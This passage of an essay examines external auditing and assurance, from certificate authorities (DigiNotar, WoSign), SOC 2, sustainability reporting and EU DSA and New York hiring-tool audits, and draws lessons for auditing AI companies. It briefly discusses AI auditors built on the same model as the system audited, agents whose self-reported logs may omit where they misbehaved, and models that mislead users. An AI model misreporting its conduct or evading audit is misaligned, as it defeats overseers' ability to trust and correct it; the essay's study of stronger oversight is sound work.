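The Accord, a voluntary agreement signed at the end of that September, commits companies to using outside auditors or evaluators. In November, auditors complained that it was vague. Desai, who runs Schellman, points out that it does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both meet the commitment with reviews of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have their work independently reviewed.

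Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from such rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) is open about this interest, and argues that a credible market would protect both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by cheaper, careless ones. The commercial motive does not make the complaint wrong. In Gujarat, too, an auditor who insisted on honest measurements risked losing work to someone less strict.

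Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They may well sign contracts before anyone has settled what "independent" means.

Anthropic has proposed regulation that comes closer to the Gujarat reform. As The Decoder reports, developers of the most capable models would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient one. But if the developer pays the evaluator directly, the fee is a financial tie, so the plan would work better if evaluators were paid from a common pool. Assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from, and few organisations can currently assess a frontier model. Some of those already work with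 several developers.

### When the auditor is also an AI

The rules so far concern people and money. An audit firm could satisfy all of them and still use an AI tool built on the model it is auditing, then feed that tool logs produced by the system under audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade.

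| Grade | Control of the auditor | Protection of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | None, because the AI agent gives its own account |
| 1 | A second team reports to the same managers | The agent cannot alter the logs, but its provider can |
| 2 | The company pays a separate organisation | Nobody can alter a record unnoticed once the system has committed it |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | Secure hardware or similar methods also prevent anyone from fabricating the record beforehand |

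An AI auditor scores 0 on shared technology if it uses the same model as the system it audits. A human who repeats an important check scores 3 for that check, because people share none of the AI's components.

Suppose a company pays an outside firm to audit its AI agent. The firm's tool runs on the same model as the agent and reads logs that the company controls. The audit gets 2 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0, the lowest of the three. If the firm's staff repeat all the important checks themselves, the overall grade rises to 1, now limited by the logs. Changing who pays would not improve the grade in either case.

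Shared technology matters because two copies of a model tend to miss the same things. Suppose two systems each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If each misses 10% of faults and the misses are uncorrelated, both systems miss 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, both miss 10%, because the second system catches nothing that the first missed.

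Adding more AI auditors helps less when they are correlated with one another. If every pair of *n* auditors has the same correlation *ρ*, the group is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Switching to another developer's model may not fully solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes.

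They also calculated that a conventional internal audit with a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs would surface 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure comes from a mathematical model, not from observed audits. It assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and that the internal team would report a fault 60% of the time. The audit would find nothing in half the classes of fault, a result that does not depend on those two assumptions.

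Ghanem and Al-Bander say that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. This reasonably describes an accountant's final decision, but IEC 61508 has long specified different degrees of independence for different hazards. Their proposal is new in applying degrees to the auditor's software and the evidence as well as to people. Using the lowest grade as the overall result is severe, since an audit graded 3, 3 and 1 ranks the same as one graded 1, 1 and 1. Readers would do better to look at all three grades, which the proposal requires the auditor to report.

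Even a record with the highest grade for evidence can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been partial. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. A record of such a reading could be genuine and impossible to forge, yet cover only the beginning of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it excluded. An AI company's logs might likewise show no sign of tampering but omit the server where an agent misbehaved. The accountant's search for debts missing from a ledger would be useful here, provided the auditor can get records from outside the system under audit.

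## Does the assurer's profession change the result?

The ideal test of whether accountants and engineers reach different results would give both the same reports, with errors planted in them, and count the errors each found. Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because companies choose their own assurers and publish little about the work. But both professions have assured sustainability reports, and audits of the companies that secure websites have left an unusually detailed public record of failure.

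### Sustainability reports

Many large companies publish figures on their emissions, accidents and water use, and some pay an outsider to assure those figures. Accounting firms generally work under ISAE 3000 or a related standard for greenhouse gases. Engineering and certification firms often use ISO 14064-3, which covers greenhouse gas statements, or AA1000AS, which covers sustainability reports. Accounting firms had about 64% of this market by the mid-2010s, according to KPMG figures cited in *Variation in sustainability assurance practice* (2019).

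An accountant and an engineer might find different faults in the same report. Suppose a company reports the carbon dioxide from its gas boilers. An accountant might add up the gas bills and check that every site is in the total. An engineer might inspect the gas meters. If a meter reads 8% low, the bills will be wrong too, and the accountant could match them to the reported figure without finding the error. If the company has left out a factory, the engineer could approve every meter on the list and never learn of it. Neither standard prevents an assurer from doing both checks, so the difference would lie in which check each thinks of first.

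In the best-known comparative study, *Assurance on sustainability reports*, Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009) examined what leads companies to buy assurance and to choose an accounting firm, not whether the provider's profession changes the result. They applied a two-step statistical model to 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004, estimating first the decision to buy assurance and then, among buyers, the choice of provider. Companies with more need to build credibility were more likely to buy assurance, but no more likely to choose an accounting firm. Buyers were more likely to choose one in countries where business is expected to answer to workers and communities as well as shareholders.

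These results describe demand for assurance and don't show whether accountants caught more errors. The choices that Simnett and colleagues studied also make that hard to establish. Suppose large companies' draft reports contain a serious error 10% of the time and small companies' drafts 30% of the time, and every assurer catches half of the errors. If 80% of the accountants' clients are large and 80% of the engineers' clients are small, 7% of the accountants' reports will still contain an error after assurance, against 13% of the engineers'. Judged by those error rates, the accountants would look almost twice as good, even though both groups were equally skilled. *Determinants of the adoption of sustainability assurance statements* (2010) also examined why companies bought assurance, and a fair comparison of assurers would have to adjust for all of those reasons.

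Researchers have since looked at restatements, where a company corrects a figure it published earlier. Restatements are closer to what readers care about but hard to interpret. One might mean that last year's assurer was careless or that this year's is strict, and a company whose assurer never finds anything will have no restatements. Experiments on readers' trust have a different weakness, since readers may prefer a well-known accounting firm for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

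Unlike much of this research, O'Dwyer's *The case of sustainability assurance* (2011) observed assurers at work. It followed practitioners in two of the four largest accounting firms as they tried to build the new service, and found that their efforts to innovate were fragile. Financial auditors usually set materiality as a percentage of profit, which doesn't help in deciding which injuries or spills are material. *Processes of auditability in sustainability assurance*, by Canning, O'Dwyer and Georgakopoulos, describes accountants and non-accountants settling such questions together, combining formal audit knowledge with unwritten experience and seeking a consensus. That is probably better than either group deciding alone, though agreement among assurers doesn't show that they chose the right threshold.

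O'Dwyer, Owen and Unerman (2011), in *Seeking legitimacy for new assurance forms*, found that some assurers also talked to potential readers outside the firm, tried to say more in their published statements, and encouraged readers to influence what the assurers examined. O'Dwyer and colleagues present this as a counterexample to Michael Power's worry that new kinds of audit close down debate.

The field studies also raise a problem for the statistical ones. A researcher who sorts reports by the type of firm that signed them will count a report as "accountant-assured" even if an environmental scientist did much of the work. An AI assurance report from an accounting firm could also be the work of several professions, so its readers should ask who was on the team.

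ISSA 5000, a new standard that takes effect in 2026, may make it easier to compare professions. It comes from the same international board as ISAE 3000 and is also open to professions other than accountancy. If accountants and engineers both use it, researchers can rule out different standards as the explanation for any difference between them. Some limits will apply to both professions. For example, if a company promises to halve its emissions by 2035, ACCA's *Practitioners given practical guidance as landmark sustainability assurance standard takes effect* (2026) explains that assurance covers how the company prepared and disclosed the target, not whether it will meet it.

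### DigiNotar

A secure website shows each visitor's browser a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to an encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these after checking that the applicant controls the site. A browser accepts certificates from every authority on its approved list, so a single bad authority can endanger almost any site. Somebody with a false certificate for google.com can pose as Google and read what users send.

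To stay on the list, an authority needs regular audits. Many use WebTrust, run by the American and Canadian accounting institutes, while others use standards from ETSI, a European standards body. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, had both kinds at different times. In December 2008 PwC's *Independent Auditors' Report* on DigiNotar gave an opinion under WebTrust on one class of certificate. It accepted management's claim to have effective controls protecting keys and certificates, except that the certificates lacked a field for the type of business. By 2011 DigiNotar was relying on a certificate of conformity with ETSI's standards, issued in November 2010 and valid for three years. PwC had also done its most recent audit.

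An intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), says that DigiNotar's staff repaired a broken automatic test on 19 July, and that the test then revealed certificates that did not match the company's records. DigiNotar cancelled the ones it knew about, hired a security firm and thought it had contained the problem. It did not tell its auditor or the government.

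It had missed a certificate for google.com. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome was blocking the site. Chrome made an extra check on Google's own certificates, which most browsers didn't. By then attackers had used the false certificate against roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month.

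Fox-IT's first report took less than a week. According to SANS's *DigiNotar SSL Incident Response Report*, Fox-IT's report listed very basic failings, including out-of-date software on the public web servers, no secure central logging, and a weak password that opened every certificate server.

The accountants who audited DigiNotar could not have found the false certificates, which did not exist until eight months after the audit. On the weak security, *Rapport Evaluatie PKI*, an evaluation the Dutch government commissioned from the consultancy Logica, found that the auditors had to assess only DigiNotar's management system. The accreditation rules did not ensure that they examined the computers themselves, and ETSI's standard did not require regular penetration tests. The scheme also included a suggested number of days for an audit, which some auditors took as confirmation that they did not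 need to go as deep as an IT audit.

ETSI's standard did require DigiNotar to restrict access and separate roles, and the Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, concluded that the company had failed to do so. DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee objected that the auditors had never criticised the company for putting all its servers in one domain. OPTA replied in *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that the lack of an objection in an audit does not prove that a security measure is adequate. The principle is sound but awkward for OPTA, which, as Logica found, relied entirely on auditors' certificates in practice and until 2011 gave the whole scheme about a third of one person's time.

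Nobody outside PwC could tell whether its auditors had overlooked the weak password or never looked, because the audit reports listed only departures from the standard, not what the auditors had examined and found acceptable. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability* (Schultze, 2011), a discussion on Mozilla's security forum, one contributor set out three possibilities: a company with serious weaknesses could honestly pass the audit, DigiNotar had hidden something, or PwC had done a bad job. Each calls for a different remedy. The Dutch accreditation council reviewed the auditor's accreditation and left it in place.

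The government's auditors found that officials had relied heavily on the audit reports. In its *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2012), the Dutch Ministry of the Interior promised to add parts of an IT audit to the management audit and to require auditors to state which standard they had tested and with what result. New rules for certificates used in government also required yearly penetration tests and monthly security scans. The ministry kept private auditors but changed what they had to do. Ordinary website certificates, the type that started the crisis, stayed outside Dutch regulation, and Nico van Eijk observed in Computers & Law (2013) that the law barely covered them.

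### WoSign

The case of WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, reflects less well on its auditor, Ernst & Young (Hong Kong). The firm's audits reported some faults, including 392 certificates that shared serial numbers when each should have had its own. But *CA/WoSign Issues*, a public list kept by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, records much that the audits left out.

In April 2015 Google found that WoSign's recent certificates broke several industry rules, and said a competent auditor should have caught many of the problems. In June an applicant discovered that WoSign's free service would add other people's websites to a certificate without checking who owned them, and obtained a certificate for github.com, which hosts software for millions of programmers. WoSign cancelled the certificate the next day but took two months to fix the fault, and the following audit did not mention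 the fault. WoSign said the issue was "too technical" for most auditors to find. Mozilla replied that WoSign had a duty to tell the auditors.

A researcher noticed another fault from a screenshot in WoSign's own incident report. It seemed to show a program nearly five years out of date on the server that checked applicants. The audit criteria required recommended security patches to be installed within six months. None of the missing patches was especially serious, but Mozilla reasonably expected an auditor to notice if a company had no proper routine for installing them.

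The most damaging discovery was evidence of backdated certificates. Authorities had to stop using an old security method called SHA-1 after 31 December 2015, and browsers enforced this by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a later start date. But the authority chooses the start date, so it could issue a certificate in January and date it December. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* identified 62 suspicious certificates, all dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff normally issued this kind of certificate by hand on working days, with a visible gap for lunch, but the times on these 62 were spread across all 24 hours.

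Six of them also contained timestamps from a public log that were 10 to 28 days later than the start dates. WoSign blamed delays and a software bug. Mozilla did not believe this explanation, and also found that WoSign had secretly bought another authority, StartCom. In October 2016, Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject new certificates from both companies and that Mozilla would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young (Hong Kong).

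| Fault | Who exposed it | Was it the auditor's job to find it? |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar: one weak password for all certificate servers | Fox-IT, after the break-in | Unclear. The standard restricted access, but the audit could stop at the management system |
| DigiNotar: false certificates | DigiNotar's own test, then a Gmail user | No. The intruder issued them after the audit |
| WoSign: rule violations in many certificates | Google and WoSign | Yes, according to Google and Mozilla |
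| WoSign: certificates covering other people's websites | An applicant | Disputed. Mozilla put the duty to disclose on WoSign |
| WoSign: outdated software | An outside researcher | Yes. The criteria set a time limit for patches |
| WoSign: backdated certificates | Outside researchers and Mozilla | Unclear. Mozilla did not list this among the auditor's failures |

### Why browser makers added public logs

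The timestamps came from Certificate Transparency, a system that Google developed in the years after DigiNotar. An authority submits each certificate to a public log before issuing it. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority puts in the certificate, and browsers can refuse any certificate without one. Anyone can search the logs, so a company can watch for certificates in its name, and a researcher can look for patterns across thousands of them.

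Audits could not easily do this. Ristic (2017), a security specialist, points out that no one can verify a certificate's dates without widespread public logs. An auditor who visits once a year sees only a sample, which may not include the 62 certificates that matter. If browsers had required logging in 2011, the false google.com certificate would either have failed at once or appeared in a log that Google could search, probably weeks before a user in Iran complained.

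Browser makers soon relied on logs in deciding how to treat WoSign. Google (2016) let Chrome keep trusting some of the company's older certificates if they met its logging policy. PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, described logging as an effective way to monitor all the certificates that authorities issue. Mozilla's proposed terms for WoSign's return still included a WebTrust audit by accountants, from a firm that Mozilla had approved. They also included a review of WoSign's code by security specialists whom Mozilla would choose, and the public logging of every certificate in at least two places.

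This would be harder to copy for AI. Outsiders can check a certificate, which is a short public document, against fairly exact rules, but a model's conversations are mostly private and no rule defines exactly which of them are deceptive. A public log of each model's release date and exact version would be feasible and would at least expose a backdated safety approval.

### SOC 2 as a mass market

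SOC 2 grew out of a much narrower product, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which the AICPA issued in 1992 to deal with outsourcing. If a hundred companies used the same payroll provider, their hundred auditors would each need to know that its figures were reliable. Under SAS 70, one auditor could examine the provider and write a report for the others. Providers then began to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certificate existed, and customers took the report as proof of good security, which it was not designed to be. Around 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with several reports, including SOC 1, which kept the original purpose, and SOC 2, which gave customers the security report they had wanted.

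Many software companies now need a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign a contract. Firms such as Vanta and Drata sell software that automatically gathers the evidence for these reports. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts Vanta's annual recurring revenue at about $220 million at the time of a 2025 funding round, and Drata's at $98 million that January. Automation can improve an audit because a program can check every employee's account, while a person would check 25. But a start-up that wants the report mainly to close a sale has little reason to pay extra for a stricter auditor, so sellers compete on price and speed.

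In March 2026 an anonymous author alleged that one of them, a start-up called Delve, produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they complied fully (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to Sacra, the allegations cover 493 nearly identical SOC 2 reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. It also reports that several clients have announced they are moving to competitors. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

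Delve's explanation could account for some of the resemblance, since SOC 2 reports follow set criteria and many small software companies run on the same few cloud services. It would not account for invented evidence, if there was any. Comparing the reports with records from the clients' own systems, such as the dates when staff actually did a security review, would settle the matter.

If the allegations are true, we can learn little from them about accountants' methods, because nobody properly applied those methods. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the allegations also cover ISO 27001, a security standard whose certifiers need not be accountants. A customer would have had trouble spotting a fake accountant's report or a fake ISO 27001 certificate. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also be liable.

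### Profession, criteria, payment or access?

The client usually pays whoever does the work, so payment cannot explain much of the difference between professions. Being paid by the client may well lower standards in all of them, though. DigiNotar's auditors denied any commercial influence. Logica did not find that long relationships with clients had biased the auditors, but it could not rule out the risk.

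The criteria mattered more than the assurer's profession. An engineer hired to assess DigiNotar's management system in the same few days, with no penetration test, might have passed it too. Access mattered at least as much. Fox-IT quickly found what the auditors had not reported, but it already knew about the break-in, and it went on to copy the disks of 265 machines. Its success is therefore weak evidence that security engineers make better auditors. The public logs are stronger evidence that access matters, because they let outsiders of any profession find backdated certificates without WoSign's permission.

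Some of the difference probably comes from the profession. The criteria for WoSign's audit already covered outdated software, and an outsider noticed it in a screenshot because he knew what a current version looked like. Professional training helps most when the rules require a check but leave the assurer to recognise a bad answer. At an AI company, replacing the accountants with engineers would therefore achieve little if the engineers had to use the same SOC 2 criteria and saw only the release approvals. Giving accountants full access to the model might not achieve much either, unless someone on the team could tell a good deception test from an easy one.

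## What have legally required audits of algorithms found?

The European Union and New York City already require outside audits of some algorithms. Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. New York's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Like AI models, these systems treat different users differently and change often, so audits under the two laws are a useful trial run for AI audits.

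### What the European auditors must do

The DSA's duties range from publishing a contact address to assessing "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, children or public health. A companion law, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, explains how to audit compliance with them and borrows heavily from accounting. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, and the materiality threshold is the point beyond which errors or deviations would reasonably affect their conclusions. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of the social network formerly called Twitter by the accounting firm BDO, applied no threshold to the duty to give authorities a point of contact, presumably because a company either has one or doesn't.

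The regulation also uses the accountant's idea of audit risk, the chance that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. It has three parts: the chance of a breach before any controls (inherent risk), the chance that the company's controls miss it (control risk) and the chance that the auditor misses it too (detection risk). Accountants often multiply the three to get audit risk. If inherent risk is 50% and control risk is 40%, an auditor who wants audit risk of 5% needs tests that miss at most a quarter of the remaining breaches (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05). If the controls catch nothing, the tests can miss at most a tenth.

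Those tests can include experiments on the algorithms themselves. The rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but do not specify how much is enough.

For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why no conclusion was possible. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### The first two rounds

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). EY's clients included YouTube, Google Search, Facebook and Instagram. KPMG audited TikTok and the marketplace AliExpress, and Deloitte audited Booking.com. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not an accounting firm. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round.

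Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, and that 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative opinion overall. But a company can receive a negative overall opinion for falling short on one duty out of dozens, even if not by much. EY's first report on YouTube, which Google (2024) published, labels its negative conclusions "partial compliance".

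Conclusions on individual duties are more informative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 72% of these conclusions were positive in the first round and 79% in the second. Positive conclusions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative ones from 11% to 6%. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, calls this a steady improvement.

Some of the improvement is probably real, since companies had a year to fix what auditors had found. But these percentages leave out the duties that auditors declined to judge, so a company's record can improve because its auditor stopped giving an opinion. The figures for single companies can also mislead. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, but its auditor judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each verdict once for every duty in the article.

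### One control, three tests

Under Article 27(3) of the DSA, platforms with more than one way of ordering a feed, such as by date or by predicted interest, must let users choose an option and change it at any time, using a control that is easy to reach. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors examined this duty in the first round of audits.

| Service | Auditor | What the auditor tried to establish | Conclusion |
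|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Whether the control existed and was easy to reach | Positive |
| YouTube | EY | Whether changing the option changed the recommendations | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | Whether the options worked properly throughout the audit period | Negative |

KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year. TikTok therefore did worst on what was probably the hardest test. The audits do not show that TikTok gave its users less control than Facebook did, though a reader who compared only the conclusions might think so.

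A button that did nothing could pass EY's Facebook test, although the test is defensible because the law requires a control that lets users choose. The YouTube test is better, but EY does not report how much the recommendations changed. If turning personalisation off reduced the share of recommended videos related to a user's viewing history from 60% to 57%, the option would have an effect, but few users would notice it.

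Solarova and colleagues propose using simulated users to measure such effects. A tester could give two accounts the same viewing history, switch off personalisation on one, and compare their feeds over several weeks. This would not require the company's cooperation, but the company might detect the fake accounts, and the results might not match those of real users. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than they published.

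By the second round, no auditor reached a negative conclusion on recommender systems. KPMG also found that no service had controls mature enough for auditors to rely on alone, so auditors tested the systems' results directly, sometimes alongside the controls. This is encouraging for AI assurance because it shows that accounting firms will look beyond a company's paperwork when its controls are too weak to support a conclusion.

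### X's two auditors

X is the best case for comparing an accounting firm with a consulting firm, because it used one after the other. The consulting firm, FTI, wrote the first report, X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), following standards from ISACA, an association of IT auditors. Its team included a machine-learning specialist, former regulators and a forensic accountant. X told FTI that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI tried the tool and found that it worked worldwide. This was not a breach, but it showed that X was wrong about its own system. FTI also found that X seemed to enforce its rules differently for "verified" accounts and those with many followers.

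FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X also claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but never produced the assessment. X counted its policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to consider that leaving the posts up could also add to the risk.

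X declined to follow these recommendations, partly because the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, was investigating the same matters. X then hired BDO, which worked under ISAE 3000 and found that X met 51 requirements, in some cases with comments. For another 14, X had no occasion to use its procedures during the year, so BDO assessed only their design. BDO declined to judge ten requirements that were under investigation, including those on risk assessment and mitigation. Its overall opinion was "negative", which most readers would take to mean that it had found a breach, but BDO wrote that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without those ten.

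BDO's report is more rigorous than FTI's in some respects. It follows a recognised quality-management standard, while FTI says it has no single quality system. FTI also wrote its own definition of reasonable assurance, "absent any other definition", although the Delegated Regulation contains one. But FTI's report gives more information about how X handles risk.

FTI's profession may not be the only reason for this. BDO followed guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms that FTI does not belong to. Most of FTI's criticisms of X's risk work were also about missing assessments, which an accountant could have spotted.

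### Silence where the regulator is looking

The group's guidance advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is already investigating. For this reason, auditors gave no opinion on risk assessment and mitigation for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round.

The auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. BDO said it could not design adequate tests because it lacked documents explaining the reasons for the proceedings against X. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. These are real concerns, but an auditor can limit its opinion to the evidence it had, as FTI did. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law permits such blanket refusals.

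As a result, auditors often give no opinion on the matters the Commission cares about most. On 5 December 2025, days after the second-round reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found breaches of the rules on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access to data. BDO had declined to judge compliance with any of the three. X defended its advertising archive partly by citing the conclusions of its independent audit, but the Commission still found a breach.

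In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, its largest DSA penalty up to then (Stan 2026, *AliExpress fine*). According to the findings quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the system for detecting illegal products did not work properly, and sellers could avoid checks by listing a product in the wrong category. KPMG's first-round recommendations to AliExpress had included a clearer policy on when to carry out an extra risk assessment. Such a policy might be useful, but it would not stop sellers from listing products in the wrong category.

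The pattern may be repeating at Meta. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission provisionally concludes that Meta did not properly assess the risk from scam advertisements, which users in the EU had seen billions of times, and failed to learn from experience over four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest this. EY had given no opinion on Meta's risk assessment in the first round because the investigation was already open.

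Auditors and the Commission sometimes agree. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running, and EU officials have also called for the age checks that the site refuses to introduce (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But the accuracy of DSA auditors is hard to judge, because the Commission's decisions are the best available check on their conclusions, and auditors usually give no conclusion where the Commission is likely to make a decision.

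### Who decides what a duty means

Critics also object that companies often define the standard they must meet. BDO's report says X was responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks "as needed". The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) welcomes the disclosure of such benchmarks but criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law themselves.

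Platforms must not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In Meta's first audit, EY used stated age as the test, and Meta showed no advertisements at all to users it identified as minors. If 1,000 fourteen-year-olds joined and 300 claimed to be adults, Meta could pass this test while showing profiled advertisements to those 300. In its audit of YouTube, EY said it had checked that the service sorted adults from minors "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figure.

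Auditors can interpret the same duty differently, and a pass alone does not reveal the difference. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on whether influencers could declare paid content. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) found significant problems in how auditors of 19 services verified the companies' transparency practices.

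Better criteria can help auditors. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, under which a user's own statement is not enough proof of age. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their procedures with these guidelines, so auditors have a benchmark that the companies did not write.

These questions will soon apply to a frontier AI company. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Duties start four months after a company receives notice, so the first audit will probably cover much of 2027. The systemic risks that OpenAI must assess include those from its "algorithmic systems", a phrase broad enough to cover a model that misleads its users. Whether the audit examines that risk will depend on OpenAI's risk assessment and on how the auditor interprets the duty to assess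 systemic risks.

### New York's hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, is much narrower. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have had an independent "bias audit" of it within the past year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

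Suppose 400 people apply for a job:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 20 | 0.67 |
| White women | 100 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 1.00 |

The tool selects 25% of men and 25% of women, and 25% of white and 25% of Black applicants, so every ratio by sex or race alone would be 1.00. The city also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, which would expose the problem. American federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Under this law, an employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool.

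Any competent auditor with the same data should get the same ratio. This consistency is a great advantage over a requirement to "assess your systemic risks", but applicants learn little from the ratio. A tool that chose people at random would be useless for hiring, yet it would usually score close to 1.00 if each group were large enough. The required ratios also do not cover age or disability.

The bigger problem has been finding any audits to read. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some had no tool that it covers and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a tool counts. An employer with a poor ratio has an obvious reason to decide that its tool doesn't count, since publishing the ratio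 could help a rejected applicant sue.

The city relied largely on complaints to enforce the law, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. As with the repeat measurements at the Gujarat factories, a second check by people with no stake in the first result produced a very different one.

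### The criterion audit

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) tried to give such audits a firmer method in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They work with BABL AI, which performs bias audits under the New York law. They modelled their "criterion audit" on financial auditing. An independent auditor checks a system against a public list of criteria to decide whether it meets a law or standard. The auditor needs standardised training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be public.

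An auditor must be able to form an "unambiguous opinion" on each criterion from evidence they can get, and a system that meets all the criteria counts as compliant. For a hiring tool, a criterion might be that the company calculated impact ratios for every required group using suitable data, but it could not be simply that the tool is fair.

Lam and colleagues allow the auditor to test the system directly, but in their own procedure the company runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. They argue that an auditor who ran the tests might be too close to judge them impartially. This worry is reasonable, and their procedure costs less when a company already has a good internal audit team. But it lets the company choose the tests, and an auditor who only reads the results may miss what the company missed. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.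 Having a second firm review the auditor's direct tests would address their worry about impartiality.

The second-round DSA results in KPMG's analysis suggest how much depends on having a criterion that an auditor can check:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people the outcome of their reports and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
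| Assess systemic risks every year | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

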